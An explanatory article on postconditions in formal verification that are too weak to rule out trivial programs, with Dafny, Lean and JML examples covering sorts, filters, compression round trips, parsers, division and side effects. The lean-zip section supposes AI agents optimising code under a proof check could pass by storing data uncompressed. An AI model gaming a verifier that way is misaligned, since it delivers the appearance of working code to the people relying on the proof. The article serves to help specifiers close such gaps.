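# Postconditions weak enough for trivial programs to satisfy

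## What a postcondition is, and when it is too weak

A postcondition is a formal statement of what must be true of a program's result when the program finishes. It usually comes with a precondition, which states what must be true of the program's input. These two conditions and the types of the inputs and outputs make up a specification. A verifier is a tool that accepts a program only if it can prove that the program meets its specification. The proof covers every input the precondition allows, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried.

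However, the proof covers only what the postcondition states. If the postcondition omits something its author wanted, a program that omits the same thing will pass. Some postconditions omit so much that a program that does nothing useful will pass. The standard example is a sorting specification that requires only ordered output, which a program can meet by always returning an empty list.

Much of the recent work on such gaps uses one of three verifiers. Dafny is a programming language with built-in specification clauses and a verifier that runs as part of the compiler. Verus adds the same kind of clauses to Rust. Both rely on an automatic solver for the logical reasoning, as *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) explains. Lean is a proof assistant that checks proofs a person or a language model builds from commands called tactics.

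### The Hoare triple

The usual way to write a program together with its conditions is the Hoare triple, {P} program {Q}. It means that if the precondition P is true before the program runs, the postcondition Q is true when the program completes. The notation goes back to 1969 and Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, where the braces stood around the program instead of the conditions. In Dafny, P goes into `requires` clauses and Q into `ensures` clauses. This method adapts an example from Dafny's *Getting Started* guide:

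```
method SumDiff(a: int, b: int) returns (hi: int, lo: int)
  requires 0 < b
  ensures lo < a < hi
{
  hi := a + b;
  lo := a - b;
}
```

Read as a triple, the specification means that if b is greater than zero before the call, then lo is less than a and hi is greater than a afterwards. Without the `requires` line, Dafny rejects the method because b could be zero or negative, and a + b would then not exceed a. The caller must prove that b is positive, and the body may assume it. After the call, the caller may rely on `lo < a < hi` but on nothing else about the result, because Dafny ignores the bodies of other methods and uses only their specifications.

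The `ensures` clause contains no sum or difference, so Dafny also accepts the body `hi := a + 1; lo := a - 1;`, which doesn't use `b`.

For either body, Dafny proves that the `ensures` clause holds wherever the method can return, for all integers a and b that satisfy the `requires` clause. By default, it also proves that the method terminates and that no run-time error occurs, such as a division by zero or an out-of-range array index. Dafny translates the program and its clauses into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, Z3. When Z3 fails to prove a formula, the program may be wrong or the proof may be too hard for Z3, so a rejection is harder to interpret than an acceptance.

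When Dafny accepts a program, that result still depends on things Dafny does not prove. According to Dafny's reference manual, the verifier assumes the postcondition of any method that has no body, as happens when the real code is in another language. The result also depends on the tools. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) notes that neither Dafny's verifier nor its compiler has a correctness proof, and that both have had soundness bugs, which are errors that can let a false claim through. The operating system kernel seL4 has one of the most thorough proofs in existence, yet its *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the consistency of the underlying logic and the correctness of the proof checker among the assumptions. Better tools can reduce these risks, but they do little about the remaining assumption, that the specification describes what its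 author wanted. The Dafny guide acknowledges that the verifier moves the burden from writing code without bugs to writing annotations without bugs.

### Strong and weak specifications

It helps to think of a specification as a set of allowed pairs, each made of an input and an output. Write P(x) for the precondition on an input x, and Q(x, y) for the postcondition on x and an output y. The specification allows the set

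$$S = \{(x, y) : \text{if } P(x) \text{ then } Q(x, y)\}.$$

If the precondition excludes an input, S contains that input paired with every possible output. A program meets the specification when every input-output pair it produces is in S. If one specification's set is a proper subset of another's, the first specification is stronger and the second is weaker.

The rule of consequence in Hoare's paper governs this ordering. A program that guarantees a statement R also guarantees everything R implies. In terms of sets, pairs that all lie in one set also lie in any larger set containing it. So a correct program satisfies the right specification and every weaker one, and a successful proof about a correct program does not show how weak its postcondition is.

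The Dafny guide illustrates the ordering with a method `Abs`, which should return the absolute value y of an integer x. The first postcondition requires just that y is not negative, and the guide then adds clauses until only the absolute value satisfies them. The arrow `==>` means "implies".

| Postcondition | Outputs allowed for x = 3 | Outputs allowed for x = −3 | A wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
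| `0 <= y` | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | return 0 |
| the same, and `0 <= x ==> y == x` | 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | return x if it is not negative, otherwise 0 |
| the same, and `x < 0 ==> y == -x` | 3 | 3 | none |

The single clause `0 <= y && (y == x || y == -x)` allows exactly the same pairs as the three clauses in the bottom row, so the number of clauses is a poor guide to a postcondition's strength.

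With the first postcondition, the verifier cannot prove in calling code that `Abs(3)` returns 3, even if the body is correct. People can discover a weak postcondition this way by accident, when other verified code needs the missing fact. This cannot happen for a method that no verified code calls.

Let W be the set of pairs that the specifier would call right. A postcondition is weak if it allows some pair outside W. Researchers usually compare S with W on two properties. A postcondition is correct if it accepts every right output, so that W lies inside S. It is complete if it rejects every wrong output, so that S lies inside W. Names vary between papers, and *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses "soundness" for correctness but keeps "completeness". A weak postcondition is an incomplete one, and it can still be correct.

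Correctness is the easier property to achieve, because a postcondition can be correct by claiming very little. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) tested several language models and found that, for each one, simple postconditions were more likely to be correct. This is expected, since a postcondition that rules out less has fewer chances to rule out a right answer. A score for correctness alone therefore favors weak postconditions.

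### The two extremes

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, marks the ends of the scale with two specifications that allow every possible pair.

The postcondition `ensures true` holds for any output. The verifier has nothing to prove about the result, so a method can return a constant, or its own input, and pass. Dafny supplies `ensures true` by default when a method has no `ensures` clause. Translation can also introduce it. When Bursuc and colleagues used language models to translate specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean, they had a second model compare each translation with its source, partly to catch cases where `ensures true` had replaced a complex postcondition.

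A triple only constrains runs that start from an input satisfying the precondition. With `requires false` there are no such inputs, so every program satisfies the triple, and the set S is the same as for `ensures true`. The difference is in what callers can do. They can use a method with `ensures true`, although its postcondition gives them no information. To call a method with `requires false`, they would first have to prove a falsehood, so verified code can never execute the call. Few people would write `requires false` on purpose, but two contradictory clauses, such as `requires 0 < b` and `requires b < 0`, have the same effect and are easier to write by accident. Dafny's 2023 post on proof dependencies describes an option that warns when a proof succeeds only because its assumptions conflict.

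Most real specifications fall between these extremes, and either the precondition or the postcondition can be at fault. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in the Java Modeling Language, a specification notation for Java. The method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote its specification, and the verifier OpenJML accepted it. For a lowercase letter, the postcondition is only that the result is some uppercase letter, so a method that returned "A" for every input would also satisfy the specification. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. Misu and colleagues explain that the postcondition (the `ensures` clause) has to become stronger and the precondition (the `requires` clause) weaker, and both repairs remove wrong pairs from S.

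### Partial and total correctness

A program can also do nothing and pass by never finishing, because Hoare's triple expresses only partial correctness. A program is partially correct if its result is right whenever it finishes, and totally correct if it also always finishes. The 1969 paper states that the postcondition describes the results "provided that the program successfully terminates".

The paper's worked example shows that, under the proviso, a proof can succeed for a program that does not always finish. The program divides x by y, both non-negative integers, by repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0, and as long as y is no greater than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition is that r is less than y and that x = r + y × q. There is no precondition, so y can be 0, in which case each subtraction leaves r unchanged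 and the loop runs forever. No program that finished could meet the postcondition for that input, because no non-negative remainder is less than 0. The proof is still valid, so Hoare describes the theorem as a necessary condition for the program's correctness, not a sufficient one.

Under partial correctness, an endless loop satisfies every postcondition, including `ensures false`, because it never produces a pair that could lie outside S. Dafny prevents this by requiring a termination proof by default, so it would reject the division loop until its author added `requires 0 < y`. An author can turn off this requirement for a loop or a compiled method with the clause `decreases *`.

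### Deliberate looseness

A postcondition can allow several outputs for one input without being weak. Suppose a program must find a shortest path between two points on a map, and three routes tie for shortest. If any of them is acceptable, then W contains all three, and a good postcondition requires a path from start to finish such that no other path is shorter. It accepts all three routes and rejects every longer one, so it is correct and complete even though it does not determine the output. A postcondition that allowed only one of the three would reject correct outputs.

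Specifiers also deliberately leave open how a program computes its result. The Proofs and Intuitions post gives a hypothetical specification that defines sorted output as whatever the merge sort algorithm would produce. This clause excludes every wrong output, but it ties the specification to the details of one algorithm, when a specification is meant to state only what the program should do.

A reader cannot always tell from a postcondition alone which freedoms its writer intended. Lahiri's article discusses the request to remove duplicates from a list, which has two readings. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Lahiri writes a postcondition for the second reading: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs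 exactly once in the input is in the result. This separates the two readings, as the article intends, but it also accepts 4, 3, 1 and even 1, 1, 3, 4, because it constrains which numbers appear but not their order or count. A user who asked to remove duplicates might well not care about the order but would hardly want a second 1. Telling an intended freedom from a gap in the postcondition therefore requires knowing what the user wanted.

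That knowledge is rarely written down. Lahiri argues that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right, and *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for postconditions, gives the lack of a single canonical specification as the basic difficulty in measuring completeness. Tests and deliberately altered outputs can stand in for W, but only to the extent that they are well chosen.

### The postcondition as an acceptance test

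Weak postconditions mattered less when the person who wrote the specification also wrote the program, or at least read it. In what Bursuc and colleagues call vericoding, a language model receives a formal specification and returns both the code and the proof, which a verifier then checks. Lahiri observes that developers increasingly take code from models with little or no review, and concludes that formal specifications become the only check that can keep up with the volume. The proof then replaces reading the code. Some of the Lean tasks in the vericoding benchmark also have unit tests, but where there is no second check, nobody checks what the postcondition omits. Dafny accepts the second version of `SumDiff`, though a programmer who read it would probably ask why it never uses b.

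## A sort that only has to return ordered output

A first attempt at specifying a sort usually states that the output is in order: for all positions i before j, the element at i is no greater than the element at j. For a Dafny method that takes a list `a` and returns a list `b`, this becomes:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
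```

The `ensures` clause does not mention `a`, so a method can satisfy it for any input by returning any ordered list, without reading `a`. The empty list passes because it has no two positions to compare. A list of zeros and the list 1, 2, 3, …, n also pass. A University of Washington teaching slide headed "Another classic mis-specification" shows a loop that writes i into position i of an array.

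### Adding clauses one at a time

A better specification has to relate the output `b` to the input `a`. Several clauses do this. To compare how much each one excludes, suppose the input is [2, 1, 1] and every element of the output is 1, 2 or 3. There are 27 such lists of length three, and only [1, 1, 2] is correct.

| Clauses | Outputs allowed for [2, 1, 1] | A wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
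| ordered | every ordered list of any length | return the empty list |
| ordered, same length | 111, 112, 113, 122, 123, 133, 222, 223, 233, 333 | return as many 1s as the input has elements |
| ordered, same length, same set of values | 112, 122 | sort the distinct values, then repeat the largest until the length is right |
| ordered, same values with the same multiplicities | 112 | none |

The length clause, `|b| == |a|`, rules out the empty list and little else. An exercise in the University of Texas at Austin's *Specifications for a Sorting Program* has the input 7, 7, 2, 3, 6 and the output 2, 3, 5, 6, 7. The output is ordered and has the right length, but it contains a 5 that was not in the input and only one of the two 7s.

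Requiring the same set of values, written `forall x :: x in b <==> x in a` in Dafny, excludes the stray 5. A program now has to find the distinct values and put them in order, so it is no longer trivial, but it can still turn [2, 1, 1] into [1, 2, 2]. Without the length clause, it could also return [1, 2], dropping the duplicate.

The missing clause is `multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. A multiset records how many times each element occurs and ignores order, so the clause means that `b` is a permutation of `a`. It implies both the length clause and the same-set clause, so an author can delete them. Together with the ordering clause, it allows exactly one output for each input, because the copies of the smallest value must come first, then the copies of the next smallest, and so on.

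The number of acceptable outputs grows quickly with the length of the list. The number of copies of each value determines an ordered list, so there are $\binom{n+k-1}{n}$ ordered lists of length n with k possible values. This gives 10 lists when n and k are both 3, and 92,378 when both are 10. If the list must also contain exactly the d distinct values of the input, the only remaining choice is which d − 1 of the n − 1 gaps between neighbors contain an increase, which leaves $\binom{n-1}{d-1}$ lists. Ten numbers with five distinct values allow 126 outputs, but ten different numbers allow only one, so tests on lists without repeats won't reveal the problem with the same-set specification.

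Masaryk University's *Vague postconditions and proving correctness of algorithms* answers students who asked whether a sort's postcondition needs to require that the output be a permutation of the input. The page gives a false selection sort that overwrites each element with the largest value in the list plus the element's position. This sort satisfies the loop invariant from the class's correctness argument. It also passes a test on up to 1,000 random lists when the test checks only the order. When the test also compares how often each value occurs, the sort fails on [0, 0], which it turns into [0, 1].

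The ordering clause is just as necessary. The permutation clause alone allows 211, 121 and 112, so a program could return its input unchanged. Sullivan, in *Specifications in Practice*, defines a correct sort in Lean by both conditions, but mistakenly says that the permutation condition alone would accept an empty list or a constant one, when the empty list is a permutation only of itself.

### Arrays sorted in place, and records with equal keys

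Many sorting programs rearrange an array in place and return nothing. Returning an empty list is then impossible, because a Dafny array cannot change its length, but filling the array with zeros still satisfies the ordering clause. By the time the postcondition applies, the program has overwritten the original contents, so the specification needs a way to refer to them. In Dafny, `old(...)` gives the value that an expression had at the start of the call:

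```
method SortInPlace(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == old(multiset(a[..]))
```

Here `a[..]` means the contents of the array as a list. Course code from the University of Scranton (2025) uses the same final clause for `Partition`, the central step of quicksort. Without `old`, the clause compares the new contents with themselves, so it is true whatever the program does. Writing `old(a)[..]` instead of `old(a[..])` has the same effect, because `a` is only a reference to the array. The reference has not changed, so the brackets read the new contents.

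When a program sorts records, two different records can have the same key. The Texas specification is for sorting entries, such as those in a phone book, by name, and it lets entries with equal keys appear in either order. Suppose a program sorts the records (2, x), (1, y) and (1, z) by number. The ordering and permutation clauses allow both y, z, x and z, y, x. This looseness is deliberate if the user doesn't care about ties, but the specification is too weak if the user wants a stable sort, which keeps tied records in their original order and so rules out z, y, x.

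A specification can require stability by stating that, for every key, the records with that key form the same list before and after the sort. Since every record has a key, this clause also ensures that no records are lost or duplicated, which makes the permutation clause redundant.

A permutation clause for records has to compare whole records. If it compared only the keys, a program could satisfy the postcondition by sorting the names in a phone book and leaving the telephone numbers where they were. Many people would then be listed with someone else's number.

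### The example in published proofs

The permutation clause was missing from some of the first published proofs about programs of this kind. In 1971 Hoare proved the correctness of FIND, a program that rearranges an array around a position f so that nothing to the left of f is larger than the element at f and nothing to the right is smaller. *Formal Proof of a Program* (Filliâtre, 2001) reproduces Hoare's annotated program, and its postcondition states only that ordering, so an array full of zeros satisfies it.

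Hoare addressed this issue in a separate passage at the end of the 1971 paper, where he argued that the program changes the array only by exchanging pairs of elements, and that any series of exchanges produces a permutation. According to Filliâtre, Hoare was satisfied with this informal argument and expected a formal one to be tedious. Filliâtre's own version, in the proof assistant Coq, includes a clause requiring the final array to be a permutation of the initial one. Dijkstra's *Smoothsort, an alternative for sorting in situ* covers the point in a parenthesis, also on the grounds that the program only swaps elements.

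The swapping argument is valid, but it relies on the program's text rather than the specification. A person reading the program can confirm it quickly, but a verifier that checks only the ordering clause will also accept a program that overwrites elements. Another course page, the University of Scranton's *Solution of 2-Color version of the Dutch National Flag Problem*, makes it a rule that the program may change the array only by swapping. This fixes the specification as long as something enforces the rule.

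By 1976 the omission was common enough to attract criticism. Gerhart (1976), *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*, includes a paper written with Lawrence Yelowitz about errors in published examples of formal specification, systematic program construction and program proving. The paper's entry on sorting and searching cites work by King, Deutsch, Mills, and McGowan and Kelly from 1969 to 1975, and notes that the examples often omit the permutation clause. It credits London and Hoare, both writing in 1971, with observing that a loop setting every element to 0 would then count as a sort.

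Gerhart and Yelowitz came across these errors in their ordinary reading, not in a survey of the literature, so "often" is an impression, not a measured rate. They did not object to proving order and permutation separately, which can save effort, provided the author states that order is only part of the specification. They also recommended what they called the absurd program test, which is to look for the shortest program that satisfies a specification.

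Their paper contains a less obvious warning about defining a permutation. Proofs about sorting often use three facts: an array is a permutation of itself, swapping two elements gives a permutation, and a permutation of a permutation is a permutation. These facts are safe to use in a proof, but they do not define "permutation", because the relation "has the same sum" also satisfies all three. If "permutation" meant "has the same sum", [0, 0, 4] would be an acceptable result of sorting [2, 1, 1].

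Ordinary statements of the sorting problem rarely omit the requirement that the output be a permutation of the input. Lacher (2004), in *Sorting and Related Topics*, requires both permutation and order, as algorithms courses usually do. People tend to drop the permutation clause when they translate the statement into logic, though recent verified sorts include it. Toccata's *I can't believe it can sort*, a proof in the verification tool Why3, has one clause for order and one for permutation, and repeats the permutation clause as an invariant of both loops.

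### Filters, merges and other missing relations

The permutation clause is a relational clause, which ties the output to the input. A filter needs one too. Suppose a program should keep the even numbers in [4, 1, 2, 4] and return [4, 2, 4]. The empty list satisfies the clause "every element of the output is even". It also satisfies "every element of the output occurs in the input", even though that clause mentions the input. Requiring every even number in the input to occur in the output excludes the empty list but still allows [2, 4]. Requiring the right number of copies as well leaves three arrangements of 4, 4 and 2, and requiring the original order leaves only [4, 2, 4].

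In a study of programs that manage queues, Gerhart's report classifies differences between input and output elements as loss, duplication or reordering. A permutation clause rules out loss and duplication but permits reordering. This suits a sort but not a queue, where elements must leave in the order they arrived.

A merge combines two ordered lists into one. Sullivan's Lean specification requires the output to be ordered and to be a permutation of the two inputs joined together. Without the permutation clause, a program could return the empty list. If the clause named only one of the inputs, a program could return that input and ignore the other. Sullivan's program joins the lists and sorts the result, without using the fact that they were already ordered. This is slower than a real merge but meets the specification.

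A search should not change its input, but a specification can omit this requirement too. Gerhart and Yelowitz examined searches whose postcondition was roughly that either the table holds the key at position I or the key is not in the table. One program satisfies this by writing the key into position 1 and reporting that position. Another sets the table's length to zero, so that the key is not in it. Gerhart and Yelowitz suggested an explicit convention about which variables a program may change. Dafny has such a convention. A method can write to an existing array only if its `modifies` clause permits it, so a search without a `modifies` clause cannot use either trick. An in-place sort needs permission to write to its array, so only its `ensures` clauses protect the contents.

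A specification can also omit the relation between the output and a fixed set of values. A magic square of size N contains each number from 1 to N² once, and its rows, columns and main diagonals all have the same sum. Gerhart's 1972 thesis verified a program that generates such squares, but the specification required only the equal sums, so a square full of zeros would satisfy it. Gerhart and Yelowitz explain that the author was absorbed in a difficult proof and forgot the requirement on which numbers appear. They also retell a story about a professor who set the same incomplete specification as homework and received a program that filled the square with zeros.

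### The compression round trip

Compression software has a natural specification that does mention the input. Decompressing the compressed data must return the original:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Two functions that return their input unchanged satisfy this equation, even though it determines the final result exactly. It constrains the two programs as a pair but barely restricts the compressed data, requiring only that different inputs have different compressed forms.

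Requiring the compressed data to always be shorter would make the specification impossible to meet. There are $2^n$ strings of n bits but only $2^n - 1$ shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one string of each length cannot shrink.

The lean-zip project has proved the round-trip law for a real compression format. De Moura (2026) reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that the project began as an experiment by Kim Morrison at the organization that develops Lean. Claude, a general-purpose AI model, translated zlib, a widely used C compression library, into Lean. It then proved that decompression returns the original data at every compression level, for any input smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about one gigabyte). A newer version of the theorem (Lean, 2026) replaces this fixed limit with a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

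Both forms require the decompressor to succeed, so a decompressor that always reported an error would not satisfy them, but a compressor and decompressor that each returned their input unchanged would.

Lean-zip also proves round trips for gzip framing and for raw DEFLATE, the compression method inside zlib, but functions that return their input can satisfy those laws too. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* lists DEFLATE, Huffman coding and the CRC32 checksum among the subjects of the proofs. Huffman coding gives common symbols shorter codes, but a proof about it rules out a trivial compressor only if something else shows that the compressor uses those codes. De Moura also reports that the Lean version passed zlib's existing test suite. A decompressor that returned its input would fail any test that gave it a file compressed by the C library.

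When de Moura wrote, an optimized version and a proof of its equivalence to the verified version were still in development. Such a proof would show that the two versions behave the same way, so the optimized version would share any errors in the verified one.

A kirancodes.me article reports about 106 million automated tests on lean-zip with its theorems and documentation removed. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they crashed the ZIP archive reader, which had no theorems, and exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime.

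If the file format is formalized, a specification can exclude functions that return their input by requiring every compressed file to be valid. Senjak (2018) formalized the DEFLATE standard in Coq and proved that a compressor and decompressor for it are inverses. But a program that wraps its input in DEFLATE's "stored" blocks, which hold uncompressed data, still produces valid files and satisfies the round-trip law without compressing anything.

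This matters when AI agents optimize a program and rely on the proof to catch their mistakes. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents repeatedly rewriting lean-zip for speed, with Lean rechecking the proof after each change. In a separate benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust. A rewrite that stored everything uncompressed could run even faster and still satisfy the round-trip property, so the benchmarks have to measure output size as well as time.

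A decompressor on its own has no round trip to prove, and its author has to find other relations. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Lean decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The decoder builds a table of states from a list of symbol probabilities, and language models proved four properties of that table:

- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol has the number of states that its probability calls for.
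- Every step from one state leads to another valid state.
- For each symbol that can occur, exactly one of its states leads to any given next state.

These properties relate the table closely to the probabilities, but the theorem applies only when the construction succeeds, so a function that always reported failure would satisfy it. That function would fail the author's unit tests, which compare results with three sample tables from the format's standard.

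## Clauses that constrain only some outputs

A program that always reports failure would satisfy the Zstandard theorem, and other specifications allow other trivial programs. Some specifications constrain only one possible answer, one of several outputs, or one part of the input range. Others constrain the result but not the other memory the program can change. Most of these clauses do relate the output to the input, so a reader who looks only for a relational clause will miss what they leave unconstrained.

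### One-way implications

One exercise on the programming website LeetCode is to decide whether an array could come from sorting some numbers and then rotating them, so that elements pushed off one end reappear at the other. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) formalize this by counting drops, which are positions where the next element is smaller. The first element counts as the one after the last. The answer is true if the array has at most one drop. It is therefore true for [4, 1, 2, 3], which drops only from 4 to 1, and false for [2, 1, 3], which drops from 2 to 1 and from 3 back to 2.

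The article shows a draft specification for Velvet, a verifier built inside Lean. Its postcondition is:

```
result = true → rotSortedProp nums
```

Here `nums` is the array and `rotSortedProp` is the property of having at most one drop. An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so the clause only rules out returning true for an array that lacks this property. A program that always returns false never makes the left side true, so it satisfies the clause.

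| Postcondition | Results allowed for [4, 1, 2, 3] | Results allowed for [2, 1, 3] | A wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `result = true → rotSortedProp nums` | true, false | false | always return false |
| `rotSortedProp nums → result = true` | true | true, false | always return true |
| `result = true ↔ rotSortedProp nums` | true | false | none |

The finished specification fixes this by using "if and only if" (`<==>` in Dafny). Reversing the implication instead would rule out one trivial program but allow another.

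Not every example exposes the gap. For [2, 1, 3], the draft allows only the right answer, so someone who tried only that array would think the clause was exact. Feng and colleagues found the problem with [1, 2, 3], where a random search for a second acceptable result found `false`.

A one-way implication is legitimate when no program could compute the exact answer. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* gives an example from work on CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. A validator compares source code with compiled code to check whether the two behave the same way. This is undecidable, meaning that no program can settle it in every case, so a validator has to return false whenever it cannot establish a match. Its specification therefore requires only that the two behave the same way when it returns true. A validator that always returned false would satisfy that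 specification, but it would never let a wrong compilation through. Dafny's own verifier also has a one-way specification, since a rejection can mean either that the program is wrong or that the proof was too hard.

### Optional and error results

A parser reads text and builds a tree that represents its grammatical structure. Some text has no valid tree, so the parser needs a way to report failure. In Dafny, it could return an optional value, which is either `Some` tree or `None`:

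```
method Parse(s: string) returns (r: Option<Tree>)
  ensures r.Some? ==> Derives(r.value, s)
```

If `Derives(t, s)` means that t is a valid tree for the text s, the clause guarantees that every tree the parser returns is valid. A parser that returns `None` for every text satisfies it. The repair is a second clause that limits when the parser may fail:

```
  ensures r.None? ==> forall t :: !Derives(t, s)
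```

In *Validating LR(1) Parsers* (2012), Jourdan, Pottier and Leroy proved a C parser sound and complete. An unverified tool generates the parser's table of actions, and a small verified interpreter runs it. Their first theorem is that if the parser accepts a text, the text is valid and the result is correct. This holds for any table, even one that rejects every text, because the interpreter catches faulty steps and reports an internal error.

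A separate theorem, called completeness, is that the parser accepts every valid text. This adds the clause about failure that the postcondition lacked. Completeness holds for only some tables, so a validator checks each new table against the grammar, and the build stops if the check fails. A further theorem rules out the internal errors.

A specification can also constrain failure by requiring the parser to return evidence for it. In *Intrinsic Verification of Parsers and Formal Grammar Theory in Dependent Lambek Calculus* (2025), a parser returns either a tree for the intended grammar or a tree for a second, "negative" grammar. A negative tree shows that the text has no valid parse only if there is also a proof that no text belongs to both grammars. Without that proof, the negative grammar could match every text, and the parser could always return a negative tree.

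CompCert's main theorem deliberately covers only compilations that succeed. Leroy notes that a compiler that always fails would therefore count as verified, "although useless". The theorem allows failure because a source program may contain an error or exceed the compiler's capacities. In Leroy's view, success on the programs people care about is a matter of quality that ordinary testing can settle, and the proof has to ensure that the compiler never silently produces wrong code.

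This is reasonable for CompCert because users would immediately notice a compiler that always failed. It is less reasonable where failure looks like a normal answer. If a program searches a list of sanctioned companies and returns `None` for "not found", users are unlikely to notice if it always returns `None`. A specification can instead state when each failure is permitted, for example by allowing "out of memory" for any input but "invalid text" only when the text is invalid.

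### Several outputs

Division of whole numbers produces a quotient q and a remainder r. The best-known fact about them is that multiplying back and adding the remainder gives the original number:

```
method Divide(a: int, b: int) returns (q: int, r: int)
  requires 0 < b
  ensures a == b * q + r
{
  q := 0;
  r := a;
}
```

Dafny accepts this body, which does no division. The equation mentions both inputs and both outputs, but it only fixes r once q is set, and the program can set q to any value. Dividing 17 by 5 could give (3, 2), (0, 17), (100, −483) or infinitely many other pairs.

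The missing clause is `0 <= r < b`. The lower bound alone still allows (0, 17), and the upper bound alone still allows (4, −3), but together they allow only (3, 2). The division program in Hoare's 1969 paper needs only the upper bound because all its variables are non-negative.

The two bounds always leave exactly one pair, by a theorem that Boute, in *The Euclidean Definition of the Functions div and mod*, attributes to Euclid. Uniqueness takes a few lines to prove. Suppose (q, r) and (q′, r′) both satisfy the clauses. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

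$$r - r' = b\,(q' - q),$$

so the difference between the remainders is a multiple of b. Both remainders lie between 0 and b − 1, so their difference is smaller than b in absolute value, and the only such multiple is 0. The remainders are therefore equal, and so are the quotients.

The opposite mistake is to constrain each output separately and leave out the equation that relates them. According to Boute, the ISO standard for the language Pascal did this for negative numbers. It defined −3 div 7 as 0 and −3 mod 7 as 4. Each value is defensible alone, but they are inconsistent together because 7 × 0 + 4 is 4, not −3.

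Toccata's *Euclidean division*, a modern version of Hoare's program, returns only the quotient. Its postcondition requires that some r exist with `result * b + r = a` and `0 <= r < b`. The postcondition needs the bounds even though the program doesn't return r. Without them, every result would pass, because r could always be `a - result * b`.

A postcondition can legitimately allow more than one result when the inputs can be negative, because programming languages follow different conventions for division. Truncation rounds the exact quotient toward zero, flooring rounds it down, and the Euclidean definition keeps the remainder non-negative. Each cell gives the quotient, then the remainder.

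| Division | Truncation | Flooring | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 by 5 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| −17 by 5 | −3, −2 | −4, 3 | −4, 3 |
| 17 by −5 | −3, 2 | −4, −3 | −3, 2 |
| −17 by −5 | 3, −2 | 3, −2 | 4, 3 |

A specification that has to suit several languages could require only that the remainder be smaller than the divisor in absolute value. This allows every pair in the table, but it also allows (4, −3) for 17 divided by 5, a result that follows none of the three conventions. To leave only the choice of convention open, the specification should keep the stricter bounds for positive inputs.

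### Part of the input range

The character-swapping method from the study by Misu and colleagues has a postcondition that covers less than half of its permitted inputs. In full, the specification that the language model wrote is:

```
requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z';
ensures (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z')
    ==> (\result >= 'A' && \result <= 'Z');
```

The precondition accepts 58 characters: the 52 unaccented letters and six symbols, such as the underscore, that lie between "Z" and "a" in the character table. For each of the 26 lowercase letters, the postcondition allows 26 results, only one of which is right. For the other 32 characters, it allows any of the 65,536 values of Java's character type. A method that turned "b" into "Q" and "B" into a question mark would satisfy the postcondition.

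An exact specification drops the `requires` clause and gives one formula for each case:

```
ensures (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z') ==> \result == (char)(c - 'a' + 'A');
ensures (c >= 'A' && c <= 'Z') ==> \result == (char)(c - 'A' + 'a');
ensures !(c >= 'a' && c <= 'z') && !(c >= 'A' && c <= 'Z')
    ==> \result == c;
```

A reader can check a postcondition written as a list of implications by looking for an input that makes every left side false. The program may return anything for that input.

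In `changeCase`, the left side of each implication is about the input, which the program does not control. For the rotated array and the parser, the left side was about the result, so a program could make it false for every input by always giving the same answer. A wrong `changeCase` program must still satisfy the clauses for the inputs they cover, so it can only be as trivial as those clauses permit. If the lowercase clause were exact and the other two were missing, the shortest program that satisfied the postcondition would still have to convert lowercase letters.

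A clause can legitimately leave the output unconstrained for inputs that have no right answer. A C program that reads beyond the end of an array has no defined behavior, and Leroy excludes source programs that "go wrong" in this way from CompCert's theorem. Requiring the compiled code to go wrong in the same way would be too strict, because an optimizing compiler may delete a division by zero whose result is never used, and the compiled program then runs without error.

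An author can exclude inputs with a precondition or with the left side of an implication in the postcondition. Both versions allow the same input-output pairs, but a caller who passes an excluded input gets an error only if the author used a precondition. With an implication, the call goes through with no guarantee about the result. Inputs that don't matter therefore belong in the precondition, so that a caller who does need them finds out they are excluded.

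### Side effects

A program can return the right result and still do damage elsewhere. Suppose a method should move n dollars from one account to another:

```
class Account { var balance: int }

method Transfer(payer: Account, payee: Account, n: int)
  requires payer != payee
  requires 0 <= n <= payer.balance
  modifies payer, payee
  ensures payee.balance == old(payee.balance) + n
{
  payee.balance := payee.balance + n;
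  payer.balance := 0;
}
```

The postcondition requires the payee to receive exactly n dollars, but it doesn't constrain the payer's final balance, and the method empties that account. Adding the clause `ensures payer.balance == old(payer.balance) - n` fixes this. The new clause also makes `payer != payee` necessary, because one balance cannot both rise and fall by n unless n is zero.

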